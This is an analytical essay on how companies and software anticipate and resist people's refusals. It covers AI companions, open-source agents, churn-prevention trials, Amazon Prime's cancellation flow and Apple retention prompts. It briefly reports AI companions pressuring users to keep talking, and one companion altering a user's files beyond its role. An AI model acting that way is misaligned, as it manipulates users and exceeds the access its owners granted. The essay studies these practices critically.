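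None of the experiments shows that people came to want longer conversations. They covered at most ten minutes after a goodbye, and enjoyment didn't rise. The replies seem to have delayed people's departure without making them want to stay. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a separate 21-day experiment in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming, which gives some reason to doubt that companions are especially so.

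### Newer evidence from users and safety tests

No independent team appears to have repeated the audit or the experiments, but newer work studies the same problem in other ways. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users of AI companions described pressure that began before any goodbye. Their companions ended each turn with another question, so the conversation had no natural stopping point. One man told his companion that he felt a bit down, then that its words had helped, and it asked how he felt now. When another user was leaving for school, his companion asked to hear about his day that evening.

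A chatbot that constantly asks questions could delay a goodbye before the user has thought of saying it, which the farewell experiments don't cover. The chatbot doesn't need to predict anything about the user, because it asks questions at every turn. Many people would like a friend who asked about their day, and it is hard to distinguish interest from pressure using these accounts alone.

Developers can test whether a chatbot lets users leave. In one dialogue from *CompanionSafe* (2026), a set of multi-turn safety tests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gives a user the receipt they asked for and doesn't try to stop them from leaving. The dialogue shows that a model can respect a user's wish to leave, but not how often it does.

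### What open-source agents do after a no

The audit recorded the replies of apps whose inner workings are private. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) instead read the code, instructions and documentation of twelve open-source projects. They did not run any of the software, so their findings describe what the programs are set up to do, not how they behave in use. They chose the projects for contrast, so the study can't show how common any design is.

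The projects concern "agents", programs that give a language model memory, timers and tools so that it can act without waiting for a message. Four are companions, four are assistants for everyday tasks, and one is both. The other three are components that add memory or timed messages to other programs. Because these agents can contact people first, users may have to refuse invitations or suggestions they never asked for.

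Four of the projects have some specific response to such a refusal.

| Project | Purpose | After the user says no | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| N.E.K.O | Companion | It waits longer before the next invitation to a mini-game | Code |
| Leon | Assistant | It makes similar suggestions less often and waits longer between them | Code, after a model has judged that the user refused |
| GAIA | Assistant | The model has an instruction not to repeat the offer | Only the prompt |
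| Miru | Companion | The user's response goes into a record of the relationship | No fixed limit |

Feng and colleagues describe no comparable response in the other eight, although two of those are memory components that don't contact users themselves.

N.E.K.O treats a refusal as "not now" and pauses its invitations, which can later resume. Leon's rule lasts longer and also covers similar suggestions that the user hasn't yet seen. In effect, Leon uses one refusal to estimate what else she would turn down, and so asks less. But its model first has to interpret her reply, and it could read "maybe later" as a refusal or as an invitation to try again. If it misreads her, the resulting rule will be wrong even if the code enforces it perfectly.

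Miru adds the user's reaction to a record of how close she and the companion are. Feng and colleagues found no code that shows her this record. It may influence how the companion treats her long after a simple pause would have ended, and she can't correct a misunderstanding she doesn't know about. Feng and colleagues suggest that a companion's messages also make refusal harder. A user can dismiss an unwanted reminder as unhelpful, but turning down a message that just says "thinking of you" may feel like rejecting someone.

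A request to forget something is also a refusal, and it may not take effect at once. When a user deletes a memory in Leon, the program marks the record as deleted and removes it permanently only after a retention period. GAIA and a companion called pulse keep old versions of facts after a correction. Ombre-Brain, a memory component for companions, fades memories by a formula that preserves those that are emotionally intense or often recalled. A painful memory the user wants to lose might therefore outlast a trivial one she wants to keep.

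### What the agents make of silence

Silence is more ambiguous than a no, and the projects handle it very differently:

- Miru's prompt tells the model that silence may be a sign of restraint and a long absence a sign of coldness. The program also keeps estimates of its own mood and the user's, and these change as the absence grows. A long silence or an unanswered message is a reason to send a light greeting.
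- dylan-heartbeat, an add-on for companions, wakes the model after a set period of silence so that it can decide whether to write.
- pulse tells the model how long the user has been away, so that it doesn't answer an old message as if she had just sent it.
- Sentient and OpenClaw, both assistants, use idle time for maintenance such as tidying their stored memories.

Miru comes closest to acting on a refusal that nobody has voiced. Its model receives a suggestion that the user may be withdrawing, and the prompt encourages contact. But the suggestion is based on little more than elapsed time, like the car wash's label for customers who hadn't booked in 30 days. If the user has gone quiet because she wants less contact, a greeting is the wrong response, though the prompt includes an instruction not to demand a reply.

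Sentient can use a guess about the user in the opposite way, to hold back its own suggestions. Before it sends one, a model estimates whether the suggestion is worth the user's attention, based on the timing, her priorities, earlier suggestions and scores for her preferences. Code then blocks suggestions that fall below a threshold, so the user isn't asked about them. Estimating usefulness is not quite the same as predicting a refusal, and nobody has tested whether the estimates match what users want.

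### Limits in code and limits in prompts

A limit written in code applies whatever the model produces. N.E.K.O's code pauses contact after a user says goodbye, Sentient's holds back notifications during quiet hours, and Miru's checks whether the user has recently been active before it delivers a message. GAIA relies on prompt instructions for some of its limits. Its prompt tells the model to stop without notifying the user if something wakes it by mistake, but no code enforces this.

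dylan-heartbeat sends messages by default. To keep quiet, its model must produce a specific marker that means "no action", and the program normally pushes any other text to the user's phone without a check. A model that wrote a thoughtful paragraph about leaving her alone, but forgot the marker, could therefore end up sending her the paragraph.

A user can't tell from the messages she receives which of these designs a chatbot uses. According to Feng and colleagues, an unwanted message from Miru or Sentient means the developers' checks missed a situation, while one from GAIA means the model ignored an instruction. If dylan-heartbeat sends one, the program may be working as intended. Feng and colleagues recommend that developers store refusals as fixed rules and send a message only if the model has actively decided to.

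Users who build their own companions can set such limits themselves, but they don't always keep them. Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten women who had built or modified companions, nearly all of whom described theirs as romantic partners. One deleted much of her own system prompt (the standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour) after the companion called it "a bit too controlling", but she kept the right to step in when it made mistakes. Another found that her companion had altered files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection, so she changed its permissions to read-only.

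## Field trials of acting on predicted cancellations

A companion app that pleads with a departing user does so after she says goodbye. Subscription businesses often act earlier, phoning or texting customers who have said nothing about leaving, because a model or a record of their usage suggests that they may. Several firms have let researchers choose at random which customers to contact. Researchers can use the customers who weren't contacted to estimate how many would have left anyway, so these trials are the most direct evidence on acting before a refusal.

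### Risk and uplift

A firm that is choosing whom to call needs to estimate uplift as well as risk. *Qini-based Uplift Regression* (2019), which analyses an insurer's retention campaign, describes uplift as the difference in response rates between customers who randomly received a campaign and customers who didn't. For customers with characteristics $x$, the uplift in retention is

$$u(x) = P(\text{cancel} \mid \text{no contact}, x) - P(\text{cancel} \mid \text{contact}, x)$$

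If $u$ is positive, contact prevents cancellations, and if it is negative, contact provokes them. A firm can't observe the same customer both with and without a call, so it has to estimate $u$ by comparing similar customers in a randomised trial.

Suppose a firm has three groups of 1,000 customers. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Cancel if left alone | Cancel if contacted | Uplift | Result of contacting all 1,000 |
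|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly gone | 80% | 79% | 1 point | 10 fewer cancellations |
| Wavering | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 100 fewer cancellations |
| Settled | 5% | 15% | -10 points | 100 more cancellations |

With 1,000 calls, the firm will prevent 10 cancellations if it ranks customers by risk and calls those closest to leaving, or 100 if it ranks them by uplift and calls those who are wavering. With 2,000 calls, it will reach both groups under either ranking and prevent 110.

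Calling everyone would undo most of this, because the calls would prompt about 100 settled customers to leave. Total cancellations would be 1,140, compared with 1,150 if the firm called nobody. A trial that measured only the average cancellation rate would show a drop from 38.3% to 38.0%, and the firm might conclude that its calls hardly affect anyone.

### A call that increased departures

The mobile phone trial in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* involved 64,147 customers of a South American operator. They paid a fixed amount each month for call credit and bought more when it ran out. Most were on far too small a plan. The average fixed fee was about $37 a month, but the average customer spent about $113.

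The operator phoned 54,089 of the customers, chosen at random, and recommended one of its two largest plans. These plans had higher fixed fees but would have lowered the total bill of a customer whose phone use stayed the same. Anyone who switched within a month got a $15 credit for each of the next three months. The operator did not contact the other 10,058 customers.

Over the next three months, 10.0% of the customers in the phone campaign left, compared with 6.4% of the others. That is roughly 1,900 extra departures, more than twice the 828 people who accepted the offer.

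The operator could easily have mistaken the offer for a success by looking only at the customers who accepted it, of whom 5.9% left, compared with 6.4% of the control group. That comparison is unfair because customers who are already planning to leave have little reason to accept a new plan. Among those who didn't accept, 10.1% left.

Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher propose two explanations. One is that the call reduced people's inertia, since someone who learns how easily she can change plans may also realise how easily she can change companies. In support, they found that 8.2% of the people who turned down the offer later switched plans anyway, without the extra credit, compared with 6.5% of the control group. The difference remained after they adjusted for the kinds of customer who tended to refuse.

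The other explanation is that the call drew customers' attention to their spending. Ascarza calls it "a wake-up call" in Columbia Business School's account. Iyengar told Knowledge at Wharton, Wharton's business magazine, that the campaign made customers question whether they were getting a good deal and look elsewhere. The effect was larger among customers whose spending varied a lot from month to month. The table compares customers in the top and bottom fifths for variability and for "overage", the amount they spent beyond their plan.

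| Past usage | Left without a call | Left after the campaign | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| High variability, low overage | 7.3% | 15.0% | +7.8 |
| High variability, high overage | 6.8% | 14.3% | +7.5 |
| Low variability, high overage | 7.5% | 9.3% | +1.8 |
| Low variability, low overage | 8.8% | 8.1% | -0.7 |

Only the two large increases are clearly more than chance, but the pattern still resembles the invented example. The groups leave at nearly the same rate when nobody calls but respond very differently to a call.

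The researchers conclude that the campaign did the most harm among customers who were already likely to leave, such as those whose usage was falling. The evidence for this is weaker, because falling usage hardly predicted departure in the control group, which the firm did not contact. There, 6.3% of customers with falling usage left, compared with 6.6% of those with rising usage. Among customers in the campaign, the figures were 10.9% and 9.0%. The campaign may have created the link between falling usage and leaving.

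People may also have disliked hearing from the company. To check, the researchers looked at a separate campaign in which the operator sent texts offering a cheap handset in return for an 18-month contract. Among those who turned it down, 0.54% left within three months, compared with 0.41% of a control group, a difference that could have been due to chance. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because a text is less intrusive than a phone call and these customers rarely left anyway. The researchers accept that distrust or reactance may have contributed.

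The operator chose these customers because they were overspending, not because a model predicted they would leave. The trial shows that contact can provoke the refusal it was meant to prevent, but it doesn't test the use of a churn score.

### Customers at risk and customers whom an offer would keep

Ascarza took up that question in a 2018 article, "Retention Futility", which has won two awards. The American Marketing Association's notice of one award, *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for "Retention Futility"*, describes the article's two field studies. In one, a North American membership organisation added a gift to some of its renewal letters. In the other, a mobile operator in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit for topping up.

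In her method, the firm first tries its offer on a random sample of customers and keeps a random control group. It then trains a model on the results to estimate how much the offer changes the behaviour of different kinds of customer. Finally, it sends the offer to the remaining customers for whom the model predicts the best response.

Choosing customers this way led to churn rates 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points lower than choosing them by risk. In some cases, sending the offer to the customers most likely to leave increased churn. The customers at highest risk are therefore often not those an offer would keep.

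However, no firm tested the two rankings against each other. Ascarza simulated the comparison using data from the trials. If a ranking would have picked 1,000 customers, some of them will have received the offer by chance and others won't. The difference in their churn rates estimates what the ranking would have achieved. This method is fair when the offers were random, but a direct test would be more convincing.

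*A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modeling and uplift modeling* (2020) describes a case even closer to the invented example. A company sent a retention offer to all its customers, and churn rose to 10%. When it used uplift modeling to pick 30% of them instead, churn fell from 9% to 7.8%.

### Calls to likely leavers and their friends

The clearest test of contacting people because of a churn score found that the calls worked. *Target the ego or target the group* (Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Belo, 2018) studied a company that sold television, internet and telephone service to more than a million households. Each month from June 2014 to January 2015, a model identified households that were likely to leave, and the researchers randomly chose which of them went on a list for the company's call centre.

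Before making any offer, an operator asked a fixed set of questions about the customer's satisfaction and judged from the answers whether she might leave. If the operator thought she would stay, he told her that her current plan suited her and ended the call. Otherwise he could offer a reduced service at a lower price, $3 off the monthly bill or $7 off.

The trial also tested whether a customer's friends could help keep her from leaving. The researchers used landline records to find households that had phoned each other in the evening, at weekends and in at least two different months. The company then called some of these friends too, with the same questions and possible offers. Its operators didn't know whether they were calling a customer who was likely to leave or a friend.

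| Whom the company listed for a call | Likely leavers in the group | Likely leavers gone by January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3,996 | 17.2% |
| Only the friends | 3,895 | 16.5% |
| Only the likely leaver | 33,312 | 15.3% |
| The likely leaver and the friends | 3,820 | 14.0% |

Putting a customer who was likely to leave on the call list cut departures by 1.9 percentage points, so the company had to list about 53 households to prevent one departure. Listing the customer's friends as well cut departures by a further 1.3 points. Calling only the friends had no detectable effect.

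These figures understate the effect of a call on those who answer, because the company reached only 51% of the likely leavers on its list. If being on the list had no effect on those it didn't reach, the drop among those who answered was about 3.7 points.

Godinho de Matos and colleagues can't say exactly why calling likely leavers' friends helped, because they didn't see what people said to one another. Likely leavers in both groups answered the phone equally often and got the same offers, so better deals can't explain it. Friends who had just renewed, or who liked the company more after the call, may have passed on a good opinion. Friends who had asked for a better deal and failed may also have convinced the likely leaver that she already had a good one. In either case, the company softened her refusal through people she knew, and she couldn't tell that their opinions were part of an effort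 to keep her.

An earlier trial, reported in *Beyond the Target Customer* (Ascarza, Ebbes and colleagues, 2016), gave free credit to some customers of a mobile operator. People connected to those customers also used their phones more and were less likely to leave, even though the company hadn't contacted them. But calls within the network were free, so a phone plan was worth more to someone whose friends stayed on the network, which isn't true of a television subscription.

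The friends also provide a rough check on whether the churn score mattered. Their average score was 0.24, compared with 0.71 for the likely leavers. The same kind of call kept some of the likely leavers but had no measurable effect on whether the friends themselves left. The friends also had much more time remaining on their contracts, which may be part of the reason.

Contract extensions also complicate the main result. Operators earned more if they got customers to extend their commitments. Over two months, the average time left on a likely leaver's contract rose by about 109 days in the group the company listed for calls and by 38 days in the group it left alone. About a sixth of the listed customers took a new offer and kept it. If they account for the whole difference, they took on an average of more than a year of extra commitment each. Some might still have been under contract in January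 2016, when the researchers counted departures. The 1.9 points may therefore include both people who were happy with a lower bill and people who still wanted to leave but would have had to pay a penalty.

It is unclear why calls backfired in the mobile trial but worked here. Godinho de Matos and colleagues point out that the mobile customers could leave without penalty, while television customers were often locked in. The mobile operator also told everyone they were on the wrong plan, while this company told contented customers that their current plan was right for them.

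An offer may not be necessary to keep customers. Godinho de Matos and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Burez and Van den Poel of the 30% of customers most likely to leave another pay-television company. Some got an invitation to an event, others got free cinema tickets, and the rest were only asked to fill in a satisfaction survey. All three approaches reduced churn, and the survey was the most profitable because it cost little. In the later trial, though, the survey doesn't seem to explain why likely leavers stayed.

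### Expected profit

A firm may not want to keep every customer it can. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* (Lemmens and Gupta, 2020) ranks customers by how much money the firm would gain from contacting them. Its model combines the offer's effect on churn, the customer's later payments and the cost of the offer, and gives more weight to prediction errors when more money is at stake. The model also calculates how many customers to contact.

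A simplified calculation shows how this changes the ranking. Suppose a customer who stays is worth £200 to the firm, and everyone who stays after a call takes a £10 discount. For a wavering customer from the earlier example, the call raises the chance of staying by 10 points, which is worth £20 on average. But 80% of these customers stay and take the discount, which costs an average of £8 per call, so each call earns £12. For a nearly gone customer, the call is worth £2 and the discount costs £2.10 on average, so the firm loses 10p. If a wavering customer were worth only £60, the firm would lose £2 per call.

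In two field experiments, this approach was significantly more profitable than competing models. Rotterdam School of Management (2020), where Lemmens works, reports that the researchers changed only which customers got the offer. They speculate that one campaign could raise a firm's overall profits by at least 4%, but they extrapolated this figure rather than measuring it in the experiments.

Ranking customers by profit also changes who benefits. Two customers may be equally likely to leave and equally open to persuasion, but the one who spends more is more likely to get the discount.

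### Longer follow-up and newer trials

Most campaigns are evaluated over the next few months, which can be too short a period to tell whether a discount was worthwhile. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports two experiments with discounts for subscribers. Eighteen months after the first, the effects on revenue were mostly negative. In the second, the two smallest discounts reduced churn the most, so a firm that offered larger ones would have spent more to keep fewer subscribers. This result is hard to explain if people stay mainly because of the price.

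More recently, *Segment Discovery* (2024) described a randomised trial of a retention message for online retail subscriptions. The firm already scored its customers by how likely they were to stay. The message had almost no effect on customers with scores above 0.6. Those with lower scores tended to become more likely to leave, so the firm's practice of choosing recipients by score was doing harm. *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) describes what appears to be the same trial, with subscriptions counted one month after the message. The 2025 paper suggests reactance or a feeling of intrusion as possible reasons, but the trial didn't test either.

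The customers driven away in this trial were those most at risk of leaving, not the safest ones as in the invented example. A firm that used a risk ranking to choose whom to contact would therefore pick the people it should leave alone. The telecoms company's calls, by contrast, reduced departures among its likely leavers. A firm can't tell from a high churn score whether contact will help or do harm, so it has to test its own message on its own customers.

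*Segment Discovery* also estimates that contacting only the 6.5% of customers with the best predicted response would raise retention by 3.9% compared with contacting nobody. This seems implausibly high. If 80% of customers would have stayed anyway, a 3.9% increase means that about 3.1% of all customers stay because of the message. Since only 6.5% of customers received it, the message would have to raise retention in that group by about 48 percentage points. The researchers chose the policy because it had the best estimated results, and picking the best of many noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the benefit. The finding that the message put off low-scoring customers doesn't depend on this estimate.

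The quality of the conversation probably matters as well. Godinho de Matos and colleagues say that part of their result depended on the skill of the call centre's operators. AI systems raised more money than professional canvassers in the donation experiment, but they might not keep more subscribers, because even a more persuasive caller could drive customers away by reminding them of what they pay. To find out, a firm would need to randomly assign customers to get a call from an AI, a call from a person, or no call.

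### Whether customers were better off

All of these trials measure who stayed or how much money the firm made. None establishes whether customers were better off, or whether those who stayed would be glad they did. A subscriber who gets $7 off her bill and still enjoys the service has probably gained. One who agreed to a longer contract during a call she didn't ask for may regret it, but both count as retained.

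Departures are just as hard to interpret, because the researchers couldn't see where the mobile customers went. Some who left after the call may have found a cheaper plan with a rival, in which case the operator's failed campaign benefited them. Others may have left in irritation and ended up paying more.

This also makes it less obvious that leaving people alone is considerate. "Sometimes, it's best to let sleeping dogs lie," Iyengar says, and that may be right for the firm. But the mobile operator's customers were overspending, and the operator called to tell them so. If it learns from the trial to stop calling people with erratic usage, those people will keep paying too much. A firm using an uplift model would also avoid contacting a subscriber who had forgotten about a service she never used, because a message might remind her to cancel. The firm would be acting on her predicted refusal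 by saying nothing, and she would keep paying.

In the next trial, researchers could also measure customers' interests at little cost. A year after the campaign, they could ask everyone in both groups, including those who had left, what they now paid, how often they used such a service and whether they were happy with the outcome. They could also offer a random half of the customers still under contract a chance to leave without a penalty. If more people accepted in the group the firm had called than in the other group, the calls had probably delayed some refusals without changing what those customers wanted.

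## What records of deployed systems show

Few companies let researchers run retention trials on their customers. Outsiders usually rely on lawsuits, leaked documents, instructions for developers or their own tests to learn how a company handles refusals. These records can show that a design was in use, but they are weaker evidence of its effects because they rarely include a control group. They also often don't show whether the company predicted anything about the individual or put the same obstacle in front of everyone.

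### Amazon's Prime cancellation process

Amazon Prime is a paid membership that includes free delivery, video and music. In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon, alleging that it enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to leave. The refusal in this case is a cancellation that the member has already decided on and is trying to complete.

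According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2023), Amazon launched its Prime cancellation process, which it called Iliad, in 2016 and didn't substantially change it in the United States until about April 2023. Joining Prime took one or two clicks, while cancelling took at least six on a computer, across four pages with fifteen options, and at least eight on a phone. People who joined through a Fire TV device couldn't cancel on it.

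To cancel on a computer, a member first had to open the "Account & Lists" menu and pick the eleventh link in its third column, which led to a page called Prime Central. There she clicked "Manage Membership" and then "End Membership". That button took her to the first of three more pages instead of ending her membership.

| Page | What the member saw | Ways to leave without cancelling | How to go on |
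|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A summary of the Prime services she had used, with invitations to start shopping, watching or listening | Links to those services, "Remind Me Later", "Keep My Benefits" | "Continue to Cancel" |
| 2 | Savings from switching to annual payment, discounts for students and people on government assistance, and a warning about losing unclaimed offers | Links to the offers, "Remind Me Later", "Keep My Membership" | "Continue to Cancel" |
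| 3 | Five choices, some of them next to warning icons | "Remind Me Later", "Keep My Membership", "Pause" | "End on [date]" or "End Now" |

The FTC points out that only "End Now" cancelled the membership immediately. This is a little harsh, since "End on [date]" also cancelled it, at the end of the period already paid for, and many subscriptions end that way. "Pause" and "Remind Me Later" are better examples of delay. A paused member paid nothing but could rejoin with one click. A member who chose a reminder got it three days before renewal and then had to start the cancellation process again. Anyone who reached the last page had seen the reminder option four times.

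Iliad also softened refusals with discounts and warnings about lost offers. Amazon routed some refusals too. Under a policy the FTC described when it amended its complaint, customer service staff had to send callers who wanted to cancel to the online process, even though the staff could have cancelled the membership themselves.

None of this required Amazon to predict who would leave, because the member had just clicked "End Membership". The first page showed each member her own use of Prime, but the complaint describes one process for everyone and no estimate of who was likely to leave. The usage summary may sometimes have worked against the company, as the calls in the South American phone trial did, because the numbers might have discouraged a member who never watched the films from staying.

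The FTC included images of the pages in its complaint, so the evidence for what they looked like is strong. Amazon's purpose is less certain. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) alleges that the process existed mainly to thwart people who wanted to cancel, and that executives slowed or rejected simpler designs because they would have hurt profits. Amazon says it works hard to make joining and cancelling "clear and simple".

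In September 2025 a federal judge ruled for the FTC on key claims about enrolment in Amazon Prime. He found "competing evidence" about whether cancellation was simple and left that question for trial, according to Subscription Insider's *Amazon Prime Faces Trial After Judge Rules Subscription Practices Violated Federal Law*. Amazon settled two days after opening arguments began, so no court decided that question. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reports that neither the company nor its executives admitted guilt.

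Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimates that unwanted enrolment or deferred cancellation affected 35 million people, so the refunds average about $43 each, or just under three months of Prime at $14.99. Amazon must also let members cancel by the same method they used to join, and the process can't be difficult, costly or time-consuming. The settlement lasts ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions*. Amazon says it only has to keep its existing process, Ho reports in the Associated Press article *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers*.

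Vice's *FTC sues Amazon over tricking users into signing up for Prime* repeats a 2022 Insider report, based on leaked internal documents, that cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced Iliad. Some members may have stayed because they took a discount or remembered that they liked the free delivery, while others may have given up partway through the process. There was no control group, so some of the fall could also have had another cause. The figure therefore can't show how many members changed their minds and how many still wanted to leave.

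### Apple's retention messages

Apple gives app developers a gentler way to discourage cancellations. People who subscribe to an app through Apple can cancel in their phone's settings without dealing with the developer. In July 2025, Apple introduced a trial version of a tool that lets developers show these people a message, according to AppleInsider's *Developers can now try special offers to persuade subscribers to stay*. Developers have been able to set up these messages through App Store Connect, the website where they manage their apps, since 4 November 2026, according to Melablog's *Come annullare gli abbonamenti Apple su iPhone e iPad*.

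When a subscriber taps "Cancel Subscription", Apple shows a page that asks her to confirm or choose "Keep Subscription". The developer can add text to this page, alone or with an image or a discount. Engadget's *What to do if your Apple apps start showing subscription retention messages* explains that users can't turn these messages off but can get past them by tapping "Cancel Subscription" again.

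AppleInsider warned that users might face an extra step. Subscription Insider's *Apple Announces New App Store Subscription Bundles and Retention Tools* reports that, according to Apple, the messages add no friction. Apple seems to be right that they add no taps, although the confirmation page now also carries a sales pitch. Apple's figures compare how many people stayed after reaching that page with and without a message, which implies that the page already existed.

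Apple offers two versions of retention messaging, and only one lets the developer treat each customer differently. In Apple's developer video *Explore Retention Messaging in App Store Connect* (2026), an engineer writes a message about yoga classes that all subscribers to a yoga plan will see if they try to cancel. Apple then adds the "best" discount each subscriber is eligible for, but the engineer doesn't say how Apple chooses it. Developers can also limit an offer to people who have paid for a minimum period, so two users of the same app may see different offers.

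In the other version, which requires Apple's approval, the developer chooses in real time what to show each customer and can suggest a different plan, such as an annual subscription in place of a monthly one. According to Apple's technical documentation, *Retention Messaging API*, Apple contacts the developer's server when a subscriber opens a page with a cancel button, before she has tapped anything on it. She may only have wanted to check the renewal date.

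Apple's request identifies the customer's subscription and language but includes no estimate of whether she will leave. A developer could look up the subscription in its own records, find a churn score and save the best discount for the people most likely to cancel. Because the request comes before she taps anything, the developer may also learn that she opened the page even if she then closes it. The documentation shows that the tool makes this possible, but not how many developers do it.

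Judging by Apple's own figures, the messages keep few people. Apple defines the "save rate" as the share of people who keep their subscription after reaching the confirmation page. On average, this rate rose by 1.4 percentage points for subscriptions with messages, which Apple describes as an 82% increase, and by 5.5 points, or 223%, for those with discounts. The percentages are large because hardly anyone stayed before. They imply that the save rate rose from about 1.7% to 3.1% with messages overall and from about 2.5% to 8.0% with discounts, so more than nine in ten people still cancelled even when offered a discount.

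Apple says results vary between developers, and it doesn't describe a randomised comparison. The save rate also doesn't measure how long people stay. Someone who accepts three free months counts as saved even if she cancels before the fourth. Apple has its own interest in keeping subscribers because it takes up to 30% of what they pay, according to Engadget.

In TV Technology's *Streaming's Subscription Reset*, Vijay Sajja, who runs the subscription software company Evergent, argues that a message on the cancellation page comes too late because subscribers have already made up their minds. He describes a "churn agent" that would predict a cancellation weeks in advance and trigger a personal offer. A subscriber who watches only one team's matches, for example, might get a cheaper package with just that team.

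Apple's low save rates fit Sajja's view that most people on the cancellation page have already decided. But he gives no results for the agent, so his article shows what vendors are selling but not whether it works. In several field trials, early contact made some customers more likely to leave. Sajja also notes that regulators are pushing for simpler cancellation. If they succeed, companies will have fewer ways to keep customers who are trying to cancel and more reason to predict who will try.

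### Review gating and preliminary prompts

Marketers use the term "review gating" for asking customers how satisfied they are, then sending the happy ones to a public review page and the others to a private form. In this case, the predicted refusal is a public complaint.

Suppose 80 of a restaurant's customers would give it five stars and 20 would give it one. If the restaurant sends everyone the public link and a quarter of each group use it, the page gets 20 good reviews and 5 bad ones, and the average is 4.2. If only the happy customers get the link, and one unhappy customer finds the page anyway, the average is about 4.8. Every review is honest and every unhappy customer has had a chance to complain, but people looking for somewhere to eat see a nearly perfect score.

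Review gating involves a very simple prediction about each customer. Someone who gives a restaurant two stars in private will probably give about two in public, so the restaurant can ask for a private rating instead of using a churn model. The customer may not realise that her answer determines which page she sees next.

There is little public evidence of how common gating is. Since 2018, Google has barred businesses from selectively asking for positive reviews, which suggests that enough of them were doing it to cause concern. In a related, better-documented case, the clothing retailer Fashion Nova agreed in 2022 to pay $4.2 million to settle FTC allegations that it had automatically published four- and five-star reviews while holding back hundreds of thousands of lower ones. Holding back reviews suppresses refusals that customers have already voiced, whereas gating makes customers less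 likely to write a public review at all.

Some apps do something similar with permissions. An iPhone app can normally show Apple's official request to send notifications only once. If the user declines, she has to go into the phone's settings to allow them later. An app can avoid using up its one chance by first showing its own screen asking whether she would like to hear about new features. If she taps "Not now", the app doesn't trigger the official request and can show its own screen again next week.

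The user has refused, but the phone's settings don't record it, so nothing stops the app from asking again. As with review gating, the app has predicted her answer to the official request by first asking an unofficial question. Anyone can see these screens on a phone, but it is less clear how many apps use them to hold back the official request and how many use them only to explain why they are asking.

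Preliminary screens can also soften a refusal. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Facebook showed its own screen before Apple's request, arguing that tracking helped keep the service free. As in the persuasion experiments, Facebook answered an objection before the user could raise it, and it didn't need to know which users objected.

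In its design guidelines, Apple tells developers that an explanatory screen shown before an official privacy request should have only one button, which leads to that request. People who want to refuse must then do so in the official request, where their answer binds the app, although the lack of a "no" button on the first screen seems coercive. For Android, Google recommends including a "no thanks" button on the explanatory screen. This lets people refuse sooner, but the app can treat their answer as provisional.

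### YouTube's feedback buttons

YouTube lets people reject a recommendation with buttons such as "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" and "Dislike". Everyone has the same buttons, and a person who presses one has already voiced the refusal. The important question is how much that refusal changes later recommendations.

Ricks and McCrosky tested how rejecting videos affects YouTube's recommendations in *Does This Button Work?* (2022), a study for Mozilla. They analysed data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting videos. Pressing the button sent YouTube a different kind of feedback depending on the volunteer's group, and in a control group it sent nothing. The researchers then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

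| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove the video from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

YouTube replied that its controls don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. This is a fair objection to part of the study's method, which would count a second video about guns as unwanted even if the person who rejected the first would be happy to see it. But people who keep pressing "Not interested" presumably expect the button to prevent more than one in nine unwanted videos.

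A later audit found a much larger effect. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), Liu, Wu and Resnick used automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" on homepage videos worked best, removing 88% of the recommendations on the topic, but it had little effect on the videos YouTube recommended beside the one playing.

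The two results may not conflict. The automated accounts had short, simple histories and rejected videos repeatedly, whereas Mozilla's volunteers had years of viewing history and rejected videos when they chose to. YouTube may also have changed its system between the studies. Mozilla's figures are several years old and may not describe YouTube today. Liu, Wu and Resnick also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, and 44% didn't know that the "Not interested" button existed, so they may have had no way to refuse a video except to ignore it.

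### Predicting disloyalty and protest

In the cases of Amazon, review gating and YouTube's buttons, the person has already clicked or said something. *Facebook Uses Artificial Intelligence to Predict Your Future Actions for Advertisers* (Biddle, The Intercept, 2018) describes a confidential Facebook document that is the best-known record of a company offering to predict disloyalty. The predicted refusal was a customer's decision to switch brands. Facebook offered to find people "at risk" of doing so, so that an advertiser could reach them before they switched.

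According to the document, Facebook's software could use a person's location, her device, the videos she watched and her similarity to her friends to make a prediction about her individually, even if she had never mentioned the brand. The law professor Frank Pasquale told The Intercept that a company that sells such a prediction has a financial interest in making it come true. Facebook could in principle do that, because it controls much of what the person sees.

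The document is good evidence that Facebook promoted such a service, but much weaker evidence that the predictions were accurate or that the adverts kept anyone loyal. Facebook said that, like other platforms, it used machine learning to show people relevant adverts, and that it didn't share individuals' personal information with advertisers. Google Analytics now openly offers firms lists of users who are likely to leave.

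Governments also try to predict refusals, and the consequences can be far worse than an unwanted advert. In China, people with a grievance against local officials can petition higher authorities, often by travelling to Beijing. Local officials have reason to stop them, since the complaints may embarrass those officials. In *"An Invisible Cage"* (2022), Mozur, Xiao and Liu of The New York Times reported that the authorities in Tianjin had bought software from Hikvision, a surveillance equipment maker, that scored petitioners on how likely they were to travel to Beijing.

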